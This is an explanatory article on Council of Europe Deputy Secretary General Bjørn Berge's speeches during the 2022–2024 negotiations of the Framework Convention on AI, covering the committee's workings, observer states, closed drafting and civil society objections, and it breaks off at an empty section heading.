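# Bjørn Berge's statements during the Council of Europe's AI treaty negotiations, 2022–2024

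## The committee, Berge's office and the record of what he said

Bjørn Berge, a former Norwegian diplomat, was Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe while its member states and a number of other states negotiated the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) worked on the text from April 2022 to March 2024. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, adopted the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 17 May 2024, and the first states signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Berge spoke publicly about the negotiations in Rome on the day they began and in Kyoto eighteen months later, when the committee was partway through the draft. His speeches show what the organisation's leadership wanted from the talks and when it expected them to end, and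 both can be checked against the committee's papers.

### The organisation and the office

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union, as the news agency Belga noted in *Council of Europe elects Alain Berset as secretary general*. People often confuse the two. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, as do non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The EU can pass laws that bind its members directly, whereas the Council of Europe works mainly through treaties, which bind only the states that choose to ratify them. The best known of these is the European Convention on Human Rights, which all 46 members have ratified and which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. The Committee of Ministers consists of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies.

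The EU took part in the AI negotiations in its own right, but its position was awkward at first because it was drafting its own AI Act at the same time. At the CAI's second plenary (full meeting), in September 2022, the EU delegation explained that the Union had not yet decided on a negotiating mandate. Until it did, neither the European Commission nor any EU member state could take an official position on the draft, though they could ask questions, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session. More than half of the Council of Europe's members therefore took their first look at the text without officially giving their views. By the third plenary, in January 2023, the Union had authorised the Commission to negotiate on matters within its exclusive competence, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that meeting.

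The Deputy Secretary General is the organisation's second-ranking official, who helps the Secretary General manage its work and stands in when required (Council of Europe, 2026). Berge took up the post on 1 March 2021, and the Parliamentary Assembly elected Tanja Gonggrijp to replace him from 1 September 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). His duties in the Council of Europe's *Biography* are mostly internal, covering the reform agenda, the programme and budget, and staff policy, and do not include AI. He knew well how the organisation worked, having spent the four years before his appointment as secretary to the Committee of Ministers, which later set up the CAI and adopted the treaty. He was also an experienced speechwriter who had drafted speeches for three Norwegian foreign ministers and published books on the craft.

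Berge had no vote on the text, because the negotiation was between states and he was an official of the host organisation. He could press the delegations to agree and tell outsiders how the work was going, but he could not commit any government. Any date or form he forecast for the treaty depended on decisions that others would make.

### From the CAHAI to the CAI

In *High Level Segment*, the first of his two Rome speeches, Berge traced the treaty to a 2019 ministerial session in Helsinki, where governments approved work on possible AI standards. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) carried out that work until 2021, producing a feasibility study and then a paper on the main elements of a possible binding instrument.

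The Council of Europe's factsheet *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 129 representatives on the CAHAI: 47 member states, 6 observer states, 26 internet companies, 24 Council of Europe bodies, 17 human rights, civil society and academic groups, and 9 international organisations. The member states included Russia, which the Committee of Ministers expelled in March 2022. Under the committee's terms of reference, the companies and civil society groups could send representatives but could not vote.

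The Committee of Ministers then created the CAI, another ad hoc committee, with terms of reference that ran from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2024, the last year provisionally, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021). The CAHAI had examined whether a legal instrument was feasible and what it might contain, and the CAI had to write one. Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, who had chaired the CAHAI, briefed the new committee at its first meeting and became its vice-chair. In September 2022 the chair and the secretariat presented an opening text, the "zero draft", which followed up most of the ideas in the CAHAI's elements paper. The CAI had elected Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, as chair in Rome, as the Council of Europe reported after the meeting, and he held the post until the committee approved the final draft.

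Delegates of the 46 member states formed the core of the CAI. Other Council of Europe bodies also took part, as did international organisations such as the EU, UNESCO and the OECD, companies that had exchanged partnership letters with the Council of Europe, and civil society and academic groups that the committee had admitted as observers. States outside the Council of Europe could participate as Observer States. The Council of Europe's web page *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists fourteen of them: eight in the Americas (Canada, the United States, Mexico, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), along with Cameroon, Ghana, Israel, Japan, Australia and the Holy See. This is the final list, so it includes five states that missed much of the negotiations. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined only in the autumn of 2023, and Australia gained observer status on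 13 December 2023, three months before the talks ended.

Between its second and seventh plenaries, the CAI also heard candidates for observer status and admitted thirteen non-state organisations, including the criminal justice group Fair Trials, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Broadcasting Union. These observers could sit in the plenary, but a Drafting Group limited to potential parties to the treaty prepared the text.

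The committee was drafting a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general principles and duties and leaves each party to decide how to carry them out in its own law. The zero draft, for example, contained a right to know when an AI system had taken, or substantially informed, a decision affecting someone's rights, and a right to have a human review that decision. It left how people would exercise those rights to each party's domestic law. This approach lets states with quite different legal systems sign the same text, but people can learn little from the text alone about what they could demand in a given country.

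The committee took time to settle on a framework convention. As late as June 2023, its papers often put the word "framework" in square brackets, which negotiators usually use to mark wording not yet agreed. Berge had called for "a new framework convention" on the first day in Rome.

### Four speeches

Four published texts by Berge from the negotiating period deal with the treaty. Two are speeches he gave on 4 April 2022. He spoke first at a high-level event at the foreign ministry in Rome, organised jointly by the Council of Europe and Italy, which then held the presidency of the Committee of Ministers. At three that afternoon he opened the CAI's first meeting with the second speech, which the Council of Europe published as *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

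The other two come from the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting of governments, companies and civil society on internet policy, held in Kyoto in October 2023. *Internet Governance Forum* is Berge's address to a session on AI and human rights on 8 October. The next day he spoke more briefly about the treaty in a general speech, *Opening statement by the DSG at the Opening Session for Stakeholders*.

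| Date | Place and occasion | Audience | Marking on the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2022 | Rome, high-level event before the CAI's first meeting | Officials, academics, business and international organisations | "As delivered" |
| 4 April 2022 | Rome, opening of the CAI's first meeting | The CAI itself | "As delivered" |
| 8 October 2023 | Kyoto, session on AI, human rights and democratic values | Governments and other forum participants | "Remarks by"; not marked as delivered |
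| 9 October 2023 | Kyoto, opening session for stakeholders | Forum participants generally | "Remarks by"; not marked as delivered |

"As delivered" in the last column is the publisher's assurance that the text follows the spoken words. The Kyoto texts carry no such assurance and may be Berge's prepared scripts. The Council of Europe's news item on the forum, *Deputy Secretary General at IGF*, quotes him calling the task of harnessing AI's benefits and limiting its dangers "a defining challenge of our times", while the text of 9 October has "a defining challenge for all of us". The item's headline has him saying that "we must harness the benefits of AI", while the text of 8 October has "we must find a way to harness" them. The differences barely affect the meaning, and it is impossible to tell whether Berge departed from his script or a press officer tidied the quotations. Either way, the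 exact Kyoto wording is less certain than the Rome wording.

Berge gave only one of the four speeches to the CAI. In the other three, he spoke about the negotiations to audiences that included many people who were not involved in them. Schneider, however, was present in Kyoto on 8 October, and Berge greeted him by name.

Berge kept speaking about the treaty after it was finished. The IGF (2024) programme lists him as introducing it at a session that December. He urged parliamentarians to help bring it into force (Council of Europe, *Parliamentarians can promote responsible AI governance*, 2025) and, in Seoul, called on all states to sign and ratify it (Council of Europe, *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, 2025). In these speeches he was promoting a settled text, so they are poor evidence of what he said during the negotiations.

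### Who opened the ten plenaries

The CAI held ten plenaries between April 2022 and March 2024, and the papers for each show who made the opening remarks. The Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2022) for the first plenary lists Berge as the only opening speaker, and the committee's *List of Decisions* (2022) records that it took note of his remarks. The published speech is consistent with both documents.

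After Rome the meetings moved to Strasbourg, and other people gave the opening remarks. Schneider opened the second plenary as chair, followed by two Council of Europe directors, Claudia Luciani (human dignity, equality and governance) and Jan Kleijssen (information society and action against crime). The Council of Europe's report on the meeting summarises what each of them said, and Berge is not among the speakers. The same three opened the third plenary in January 2023, shortly before Kleijssen retired.

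Schneider, Luciani and Patrick Penninckx, head of the Information Society Department, opened the fourth plenary in February 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for the fifth plenary, in April, records opening remarks only from Schneider, and Penninckx closed the meeting. The same three opened the sixth plenary, held from 31 May to 2 June, according to its *Meeting Report* (2023).

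Hanne Juncher, who by then held Kleijssen's old post, joined Schneider and Luciani at the seventh plenary in October 2023 and the eighth in December, according to the *Lists of Decisions* (2023) from those meetings. Only she and Schneider opened the ninth in January 2024 and the tenth in March, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on each. The committee approved the draft at the tenth.

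After Rome, the organisation's messages to the negotiators therefore mostly came from its directors. Luciani reminded the committee in January and February 2023 that the talks were still due to end that September, and Juncher told it a year later that it had to finish in March. If a summary attributes these statements only to "the Council of Europe", a reader could easily credit them to Berge by mistake.

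An agenda alone is weaker evidence of who spoke than a record made afterwards. The Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2023) for the fifth plenary, dated two months before the meeting, listed Luciani and Penninckx as opening speakers alongside Schneider, but the committee noted opening remarks only from Schneider. Either the plans changed or the secretariat did not record everyone who spoke.

Berge, too, may have spoken without being recorded. The secretariat's reports are summaries that name the people who opened a meeting or gave a presentation, but deliberately attribute most of the debate to "some Delegations". At the fourth plenary Schneider complained of leaks and explained that delegates had to be able to take positions without being quoted in public, and the secretariat raised the classification of the committee's documents from "restricted" to "confidential". Much work also took place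 outside the plenaries, in informal sessions of the Drafting Group and in the nine meetings that the Bureau, the small group that steered the committee, held between May 2022 and January 2024. Berge could have attended part of any of these, or spoken briefly at a plenary without being minuted.

It is much less likely that he formally opened a later plenary and no record of it exists. The secretariat noted the remarks of a head of department, so it is unlikely to have left out those of the Deputy Secretary General.

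Searches have found no second published address by Berge to the CAI. His office's web page, the Council of Europe's *Deputy Secretary General*, is little help because by mid-2026 it carried only speeches from that year. Other officials spoke on two later occasions when Berge might have been expected to. Agence Europe reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, announced on 15 March 2024 that the committee had finalised the text. When the organisation's leadership congratulated the CAI that September, the speaking notes, *Exchange with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2024), were for Gianluca Esposito, a Director General.

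## Rome, April 2022: why Berge wanted a binding but limited treaty

Berge argued for a treaty twice on 4 April 2022. At the public event in the foreign ministry, he explained why AI needed legal limits and which existing treaty could serve as a model. That afternoon, he told the delegates who would negotiate the text that voluntary rules were not enough, but that they should not regulate more than they had to.

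### Public fears and the Budapest model

Berge began his first speech by saying that recent books, films and television programmes had shown the great things technology might achieve, but had more often shown it taking control of people's lives. He acknowledged that these works were fiction, but thought that art "can sometimes serve as a warning" and that it reflected real unease. He said people worried that technology would take their jobs, privacy and "sense of human connection". He called these anxieties "often perfectly reasonable", but did not say how likely any of them was to come true.

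His answer was that technology must be "human-centred, and not answerable only to itself". A machine cannot answer to anyone, so the phrase makes most sense as a demand that the people who build and run AI systems answer to the law as well as to their own industry. The law Berge had in mind was the European Convention on Human Rights and the standards built on it, which he said applied online as well as offline. These cover only part of the unease he described. The Convention protects privacy but contains no right to a job, and it is hard to see how a court could remedy a general loss of human contact. Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University, told the same audience that attention to privacy and discrimination should not obscure the threat to individual freedom and democracy, according to the Council of Europe's *Global solutions to Artificial Intelligence challenges*.

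Berge then listed the organisation's existing work on technology, including its data protection treaty and its recommendations on algorithms and children's rights online. He wanted a legal framework for AI that reached "across our continent – and even beyond", modelled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It would be a framework convention that set standards and gave states a platform for co-operation "just like the Budapest Convention".

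The Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in November 2001, places three main duties on the states that join. They must criminalize certain acts, including breaking into computer systems, interfering with data and computer fraud. They must give their investigators powers to secure electronic evidence of any crime. They must also help one another with investigations, according to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

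It was attractive as a model because states outside the Council of Europe could join. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States helped to negotiate it, and in 2006 the United States became the first party from outside the Council of Europe, according to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*. Any other state can ask to join once it has a law, or at least a draft, that puts the convention into effect, and the existing parties then decide whether to invite it. On the convention's twentieth anniversary, the Council of Europe reported that it had 66 parties by October 2021 and that more than 120 states had adopted matching provisions in their criminal law. By July 2026 it had 82 parties.

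The CAHAI had used the same precedent four months before Rome. It reasoned in the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022) that AI companies and researchers work across borders, so a treaty open to non-European states would have more effect and put competitors on a more equal footing.

The comparison works for the treaty's reach but less well for its content. The Budapest Convention names particular offences and investigative powers, so it is not a framework convention. The CAHAI's *Feasibility Study* (2020) gave it as an example of an ordinary convention, which typically creates concrete rights and obligations. States also have a practical reason to join the cybercrime treaty, because it helps their police obtain evidence from abroad. A treaty of general principles on AI offers governments no such immediate practical benefit.

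The treaty's openness also failed to persuade some countries. Brazil at first declined to join, arguing that the treaty had a Western bias and that Brazil had played no part in drafting it, according to the research project EU Cyber Direct. It began the process of joining only in December 2019. South Africa, which did take part in the drafting, had signed the treaty but not ratified it by July 2026.

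### Binding rules, but no more than necessary

That afternoon, Berge told the committee that national initiatives, ethical standards and non-binding guidance were "simply not enough" in a "competitive, cross-border, commercial environment". He said the committee should therefore create "a level playing field for both AI developers and AI users". But the aim was "to regulate as much as necessary, not as much as possible", because AI was still an emerging technology with much to offer business, science and industry. He believed the member states wanted an instrument that would neither over-regulate nor stifle innovation.

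He did not explain why competition makes voluntary rules fail. The usual argument is that a company that follows a costly ethical code can lose business to a rival that ignores it. If one country turns the code into law, the rival can operate from another. A rule that binds companies in every country removes the rival's advantage.

The CAHAI had gathered some evidence for the first step. According to the Council of Europe, two consultants reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI for the committee and found broad agreement on principles but sharp disagreement about how to apply them. Transparency was the most common principle, but it was unclear whether developers should publish their source code, open their training data to inspection or do something else. Compliance with such guidelines was also voluntary. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had adopted legal frameworks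 for specific AI systems, which dealt with autonomous cars and enterprises.

Berge told the delegates "I believe we all agree" that voluntary measures fell short, and he was right that they agreed. According to the Council of Europe, the committee unanimously recommended a legally binding instrument before the meeting ended on 6 April. Microsoft's representative at the public event had also supported one.

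Opinion outside the meeting is harder to judge. *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which campaigns for civil society groups, reported that 75% of respondents to the CAHAI's 2021 consultation rejected the idea that self-regulation by companies prevents rights violations more efficiently than government regulation. But the 260 replies came from an open consultation, not a representative poll. Civil society groups, which had worked to raise awareness of the consultation, sent 31% of the replies, and businesses sent 19%. The question also did not cover whether a treaty would work better than non-binding recommendations by governments, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD.

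*Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), credits non-binding norms with significant influence, including on later legislation, and favours combining them with binding law. Berge's view was close to this. Several of the texts he had listed at the foreign ministry were non-binding, and he said that each "makes a real impact". The two speeches are consistent if he meant that voluntary standards are useful but need binding rules alongside them, which was also the CAHAI's position.

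A treaty can be both binding and limited, because it can contain only a few duties and still make them compulsory. A limited treaty is harder to combine with a level playing field. If each state decides how to apply general principles, a developer may face strict rules in one country and light ones in the next, with only the minimum in common. The CAHAI also pointed out that a level playing field requires enough states to ratify. Looser wording makes it easier for states to join, but it also leaves more room for their laws to differ.

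Much therefore depends on what "necessary" means, and Berge gave no test for it. He recommended "a prudent, fact-based approach" that combined general principles with specific norms, which almost any delegation could accept. The CAHAI had been more precise, proposing legal requirements in proportion to the risk that a system posed to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's text, the treaty proposed by the CAHAI would allow bans on systems that posed an unacceptable risk, but only where no other equally effective measure was available. Berge could have used this proposal to make his principle more specific, but he did not mention it.

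### Too little or too much

Civil society groups thought even the CAHAI's proposals were too weak. On the day Berge spoke, ECNL's *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) presented a joint statement calling for the treaty to cover AI used for national security, as well as civilian uses of systems that could also serve military purposes. The groups also wanted it to reinforce existing human rights law without replacing any of it.

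Berge's reasoning has a gap on national security. A level playing field makes commercial competition fairer, but it does little for someone whose own government is watching them. Respondents to the CAHAI's consultation had placed national security and counter-terrorism, along with justice and law enforcement, among the areas where AI most threatened rights.

During the negotiations, groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch pressed for independent oversight and bans on some uses of AI. They warned that without enforceable rights the treaty would be little more than a declaration of principles, according to Hoxtell (2025), who interviewed people involved in the talks for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*.

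The opposite worry was that detailed rules would come too early. Some respondents to the consultation, particularly from companies and technical bodies, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology, Hoxtell reports. The CAHAI itself worried that states might refuse to sign a strict convention. It also worried that, if many did sign, the rules would hold back research that could save lives, according to the Council of Europe's study. It suggested a framework convention as one way to avoid both problems, with more detailed protocols to follow if the parties wanted them.

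Berge agreed with the campaigners that the rules had to be binding, but like most governments he leaned towards caution on how much they should demand. Hoxtell found that negotiators generally put wide participation ahead of demanding provisions. EU members could accept this more easily than others because the EU's own AI Act would bind them whatever the treaty contained. The campaigners' objection therefore matters most for people in countries without comparable legislation, who have fewer other legal protections if the treaty is vague.

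### What he had already argued in Moscow

Berge had made most of this case before the negotiations began. In *Artificial Intelligence Journey 2021 Conference*, a speech he gave in Moscow on 10 November 2021, he called public fear of AI "not unreasonable" and argued that no single government could regulate the technology effectively (Berge, 2021). There too he cited the Budapest Convention as a precedent, and he said that the aim was to harness AI, not to inhibit it.

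The fears Berge described in Moscow were more specific than those in Rome. He said people did not know how AI systems worked or who was legally responsible for them, especially across borders. Automated systems could discriminate by showing job adverts to some people and not others, and companies could record and sell what people did online. A treaty can deal with these problems more directly than with a lost sense of human connection. Berge mentioned no surveillance beyond the recording and sale of internet data, and so left out monitoring by governments.

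In Moscow he also said that effective regulation required harmonised rules, legal protection and "an oversight mechanism to ensure compliance". Neither Rome speech mentions oversight of compliance. In Rome he added the points about a level playing field and regulating only as much as necessary. This is not enough to infer a change of policy, since both Rome speeches were brief and had different audiences. Still, he told the delegates more about the danger of regulating too much than about how to make states meet their commitments.

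Russia was still a member of the Council of Europe when Berge spoke in Moscow, and he named it among the 47 countries that had accepted the organisation's standards. He also welcomed the Russian bank Sberbank into the Council's partnership with digital companies. The Council expelled Russia less than three weeks before the Rome meeting. At the foreign ministry in Rome, Berge said that the war in Ukraine had "no direct relationship" to the meeting's subject, but he said it showed the need for international co-operation.

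### The decision to write a convention

When the committee first met, no one had decided whether it would write a treaty. Its Council of Europe terms of reference provided for a legal framework that "can be composed of" a binding instrument and additional texts for particular sectors. Foreign ministers meeting in Hamburg in May 2021 had said they were working towards a binding instrument while "keeping an open mind", according to Strojin's summary, which the Council of Europe recorded.

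Berge reminded the delegates to finish by autumn 2023 and told them that ministers planned to decide the final aim of the work in Turin on 20 May. "Hopefully a new convention, but this we need a decision on," he said. Without waiting for that decision, the committee recommended a binding instrument that non-member states could join. It also asked Schneider to prepare a draft before its September meeting, taking account of whatever the ministers decided.

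The ministers took decisions on AI in Turin, at a session that also dealt with the war and Russia's departure, according to the Council of Europe's *Foreign Affairs Ministers adopt decisions on social rights in Turin* (2022). About six weeks later, on 30 June, the Committee of Ministers formally instructed the CAI to "proceed speedily with the elaboration of a legally binding instrument", as the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)414* (2022) quotes it. The instrument was to focus on general principles, be conducive to innovation and be open to non-member states.

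Berge got the binding, limited and open treaty he had hoped for, though the wording "'convention'/'framework convention'" left its type undecided. The outcome is weak evidence of his influence, because the CAHAI had recommended the same main features before he spoke.

The ministers also told the committee to take account of other legal frameworks, including those still under development. The obvious one was the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed on 21 April 2021. When Berge listed related work by other organisations, he mentioned the Commission's White Paper, the Digital Markets Act (on the market power of large platforms) and the Digital Services Act (on how online services handle illegal content). He left out the AI Act, although Kilian Gross, who worked on AI policy at the Commission, had spoken about its planned AI rules at the foreign ministry event. The omission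 may have been a slip, but it was important because Berge's speech asked for work that was "complementary and not overlapping". By August 2022 the Commission saw "a very significant overlap" between the AI Act and the committee's first draft, and wanted a clause that would let EU members apply EU law among themselves.

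## Kyoto, October 2023: non-member states, companies and civil society

Berge gave his fullest published account of the negotiations on 8 October 2023, at a session on AI and human rights at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. By then the CAI had finished its first reading (one complete pass through the draft) and published a consolidated text. Berge had urged the negotiators in Rome to write a treaty, and he now asked more governments to join the talks. He also told the audience, which included companies, academics and campaigners, that people like them were already involved. Since January, civil society groups had been disputing how far this was true.

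### The treaty as Berge described it

Berge said AI would take over repetitive tasks, improve decisions by drawing on big data and "eliminating human error", and lead to scientific and medical breakthroughs. His longer list of concerns covered bias, the use of personal data, responsibility for technical failures, criminal misuse such as attacks on election systems, and the spread of hate speech and disinformation. These concerns were closer to the specific problems he had described in Moscow than to the general unease he had described in Rome. His hope of eliminating human error is hard to reconcile with his worry about bias, because a system that learns from past human decisions can repeat their mistakes.

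Berge thought regulation should start from existing law, above all the European Convention on Human Rights. As an example, he cited a European Court of Human Rights ruling that online news portals can be liable for readers' comments if they fail to remove clearly unlawful ones promptly. The example raises the question of why AI needs its own treaty if judges can apply an old convention to new technology. Berge said only that "we need to go further still on AI specifically". He did not mention that a court has to wait for someone to bring a case, whereas a treaty can require governments to look for problems beforehand.

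Berge said the new treaty would set out fundamental principles and common rules for designing, developing and using AI systems, so that they respected human rights throughout their life cycle. He did not name the principles or say whether the treaty would cover private companies or national security, which Hoxtell identifies as the two most contentious issues in the talks.

Berge had said a little more about the treaty's scope three weeks earlier in Vienna, in a speech that also dealt with cybercrime and data protection. The published text is undated, but IDSF's *Conference Programme* (2023) lists his keynote at the International Digital Security Forum on 19 September 2023. He called the treaty "horizontal in nature", meaning that it would cover every field in which people use AI, but added that he did not want to prejudge the negotiations. The sensitive uses he mentioned were public administration,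 democratic processes, the justice system and police investigations, all of which mainly involve public authorities. These remarks left unclear how far the treaty would bind companies.

### A separate method for assessing risk

Berge told the Kyoto audience that a "stand-alone, non-binding Methodology" for assessing the risks and impact of AI systems would follow the treaty. This was HUDERIA (Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment). The CAHAI had recommended such a method, and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, was developing it with the CAI's secretariat.

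Leslie and the secretariat presented an outline with five steps in September 2022, according to the Council of Europe:

1. Analyse the context: how close the system is to the actual decision, which human rights it could affect, whether it will operate in a sensitive sector and which known risk factors apply.
2. Involve the stakeholders.
3. Assess the impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
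4. Plan how to reduce any harm.
5. Repeat the process as needed over the system's life, from design until it goes out of use.

The outline left open whether HUDERIA would be part of the treaty. According to the Council of Europe, the committee decided in January 2023 to keep it separate and return to it once the treaty was finished. Berge reported that decision in Kyoto nine months later. Schneider proposed three levels: a general duty in the treaty to assess AI systems, HUDERIA to guide governments in carrying out that duty, and a more detailed model to show how to put the guidance into practice.

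A separate method is easier to revise, because states do not have to amend a treaty each time the technology changes. The decision also postponed an argument about companies. At the January 2023 meeting, Slovakia warned that requiring the method for private-sector AI would be problematic and could reduce uptake, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which attended as an observer. Its account, *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), carries the wrong year. The ICC reported that businesses were also worried about a clash with the EU's AI Act.

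However, a government can meet its duty under the treaty with a weaker method of its own. Hoxtell warns that HUDERIA's flexibility could lead countries to apply the treaty inconsistently. Berge was right about the timing, as the CAI published HUDERIA in November 2024, six months after the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty. Even states that have not signed the treaty can use HUDERIA, and a training session in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries, Hoxtell reports.

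### What an Observer State could do

Berge said the EU, Canada, the United States, Mexico, Israel and Japan were taking part in the negotiations alongside the Council of Europe's members. He announced that Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined "this week". According to the Council of Europe, the Committee of Ministers had admitted them on 4 October.

Observer States had a more active role in the CAI than their name suggests. They had no vote and paid their own costs, but they could speak and propose wording in the plenary. They could also sit in the Drafting Group, because it was open to any potential party to the treaty. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), the committee could vote on an Observer State's proposal if a member sponsored it.

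Not having a vote mattered less than it might seem, because under the same rules committees of this kind had to seek unanimous recommendations on matters of substance and could decide by majority only if unanimity proved impossible. Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations, although the United States had no vote and the Commission could rely only on the votes of EU member states.

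Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and the Holy See already had observer status with the Council of Europe, so the CAI's terms of reference admitted them from the start. The terms also listed Israel by name. Other states needed the approval of two-thirds of the Committee of Ministers, or 31 of the 46 members, to join.

Berge said there was "still time for other like-minded countries to join", as negotiators or observers. He asked the governments at the forum to consider joining the talks and predicted that they would "most likely" go on to sign the treaty, though joining did not oblige them to sign. He praised the "outstanding expertise" of Japan, the host country. According to the Council of Europe, his schedule in Kyoto included meetings with Japan's state minister of justice and with officials from its foreign and internal affairs ministries.

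States could still join the talks after much of the chance to influence the text had passed. The four Latin American states attended their first plenary in late October, after the first reading. Australia followed on 13 December, after the second reading. According to the Council of Europe, Schneider welcomed the Australian delegates in January 2024 and asked all delegations to concentrate on the unresolved passages, avoid new proposals and leave agreed wording alone. There is no evidence that Berge's appeal prompted Australia to apply. He had said in Vienna that several countries outside Europe had already asked for observer status.

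Berge also said the treaty had "the potential for truly global reach". That was a fair description of who could sign it, but the group writing it was narrower. China and India took no part, and Hoxtell argues that the limited representation of the Global South weakened the negotiations' legitimacy. Some of the absences followed from the kind of treaty the Council of Europe wanted. On 9 October Berge said other countries were welcome "where they share our objectives and values". Jan Kleijssen, then a Council of Europe director, had been blunter in September 2022, warning the CAI that undemocratic states might otherwise set the global standard. The Council of Europe reported that several delegations at that meeting, particularly from outside Europe, asked the committee to stop looking at the treaty only from a European point of view.

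### Who was allowed to draft

Berge had asked for outside help from the beginning. In Rome he told the CAI that its work should be "expert driven" and that it needed AI specialists, businesses and civil society "to contribute with their thoughts and views". In Kyoto he said the process "has not been limited to the involvement of governments alone" and called this "crucially important". He gave much the same reason both times, that outside expertise would make the proposals more relevant, effective and balanced.

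The Kyoto claim is literally true. In Vienna Berge had counted 61 representatives of civil society and industry on the committee, and Hoxtell puts the number at 68, including academics. But two larger claims he made don't fit the way the committee drafted the text. In the same Kyoto speech he said that civil society and the private sector, along with experts, were "leading and contributing to" the treaty, and the next day he called the negotiations "a true multi stakeholder process".

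According to the Council of Europe, the CAI decided in September 2022 to set up a Drafting Group, restrict it to potential parties and have it report to the plenary. But the ICC said that the United States had proposed the closed group, with support from Canada and the United Kingdom, and that the minutes presented the proposal as approved although the delegations had never formally agreed to it.

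*Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, quotes a similar report by the news site Euractiv, which said that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources added that the Americans had pressured the secretariat, which had an interest in getting them to sign the treaty. However, Schneider told the committee in January 2023 that it had already taken the decision.

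The member states had a chance to reconsider the decision in January. Six observer organisations had written to Schneider to complain, asking to join the Drafting Group or, failing that, to sit in on its meetings without speaking. They included AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations within the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe, four member states supported letting them observe the drafting more closely, but reopening a decision required two-thirds of the votes cast. The ICC reported that Slovenia and Austria had spoken in favour of using outside expertise. The United Kingdom and the EU then suggested upholding the decision, and the other countries agreed.

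The result was that participants had quite different rights:

| Participant | Vote in the CAI | Could speak in the plenary | Could join the Drafting Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The EU and Observer States | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other Council of Europe bodies | No | Yes | No |
| Companies, civil society and academic observers | No | Yes | No |

The United States and a civil society group could therefore both be "observers", but only the United States could help write the treaty. Berge did not mention this difference in Kyoto. He could not open the Drafting Group to civil society himself, but he could have described the arrangement more accurately.

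### The case for closed drafting

Schneider gave the committee two main reasons for keeping the group closed. He said that civil society, academics and companies had already helped shape the CAHAI's proposals, on which the draft built. He also said that although the Council of Europe normally involved them in making treaties, it did not have to open every discussion to them. Government officials later told Hoxtell that a group of states alone would work faster and speak more frankly, especially as delegations' positions had been leaking.

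Frankness is a stronger argument than speed for the committee's refusal to admit silent observers, because speed is only a reason to limit the number of speakers. A government may be more willing to give way if no one outside the room knows what it first demanded, and even a silent observer would know.

In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes replied that the organisation had worked more openly before. They wrote that civil society observers had attended all the CAHAI's meetings for two years and had helped to update the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. They thought the organisation was now following the example of the Budapest Convention, which it had drafted mainly to help police forces co-operate. Berge, by contrast, told the forum on 9 October that negotiating the Budapest Convention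 had taught the organisation "the importance of a multi-stakeholder approach".

Hickok, a critic of Berge, was also in Kyoto, as a panellist at the 8 October session that Schneider moderated, according to Digital Watch's *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023).

Seven civil society groups, including Access Now and the consumer organisation BEUC, also objected jointly on 28 January 2023, in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). They noted that they were "not part of the drafting group" but devoted most of the statement to what the treaty should contain. For example, they wanted it to cover public and private AI systems without blanket exemptions, and to make public bodies assess their systems and publish the results. They also cited a judgment that week by the EU's Court of Justice on the transparency of committee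 meetings, which they acknowledged did not bind the Council of Europe.

Eleven groups signed a second statement on 4 July, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023). They said they "deeply regret" that states had excluded them and Council of Europe participants from both formal and informal drafting meetings. They argued that this breached the CAI's terms of reference, which require it to strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society in its work".

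Hoxtell agrees with the groups, but the Council of Europe's terms of reference give the committee more discretion than either suggests. The instruction begins with "where relevant", which the groups left out when they quoted it. The terms also call for "an inclusive consultation process", and the groups were consulted.

### What consultation achieved

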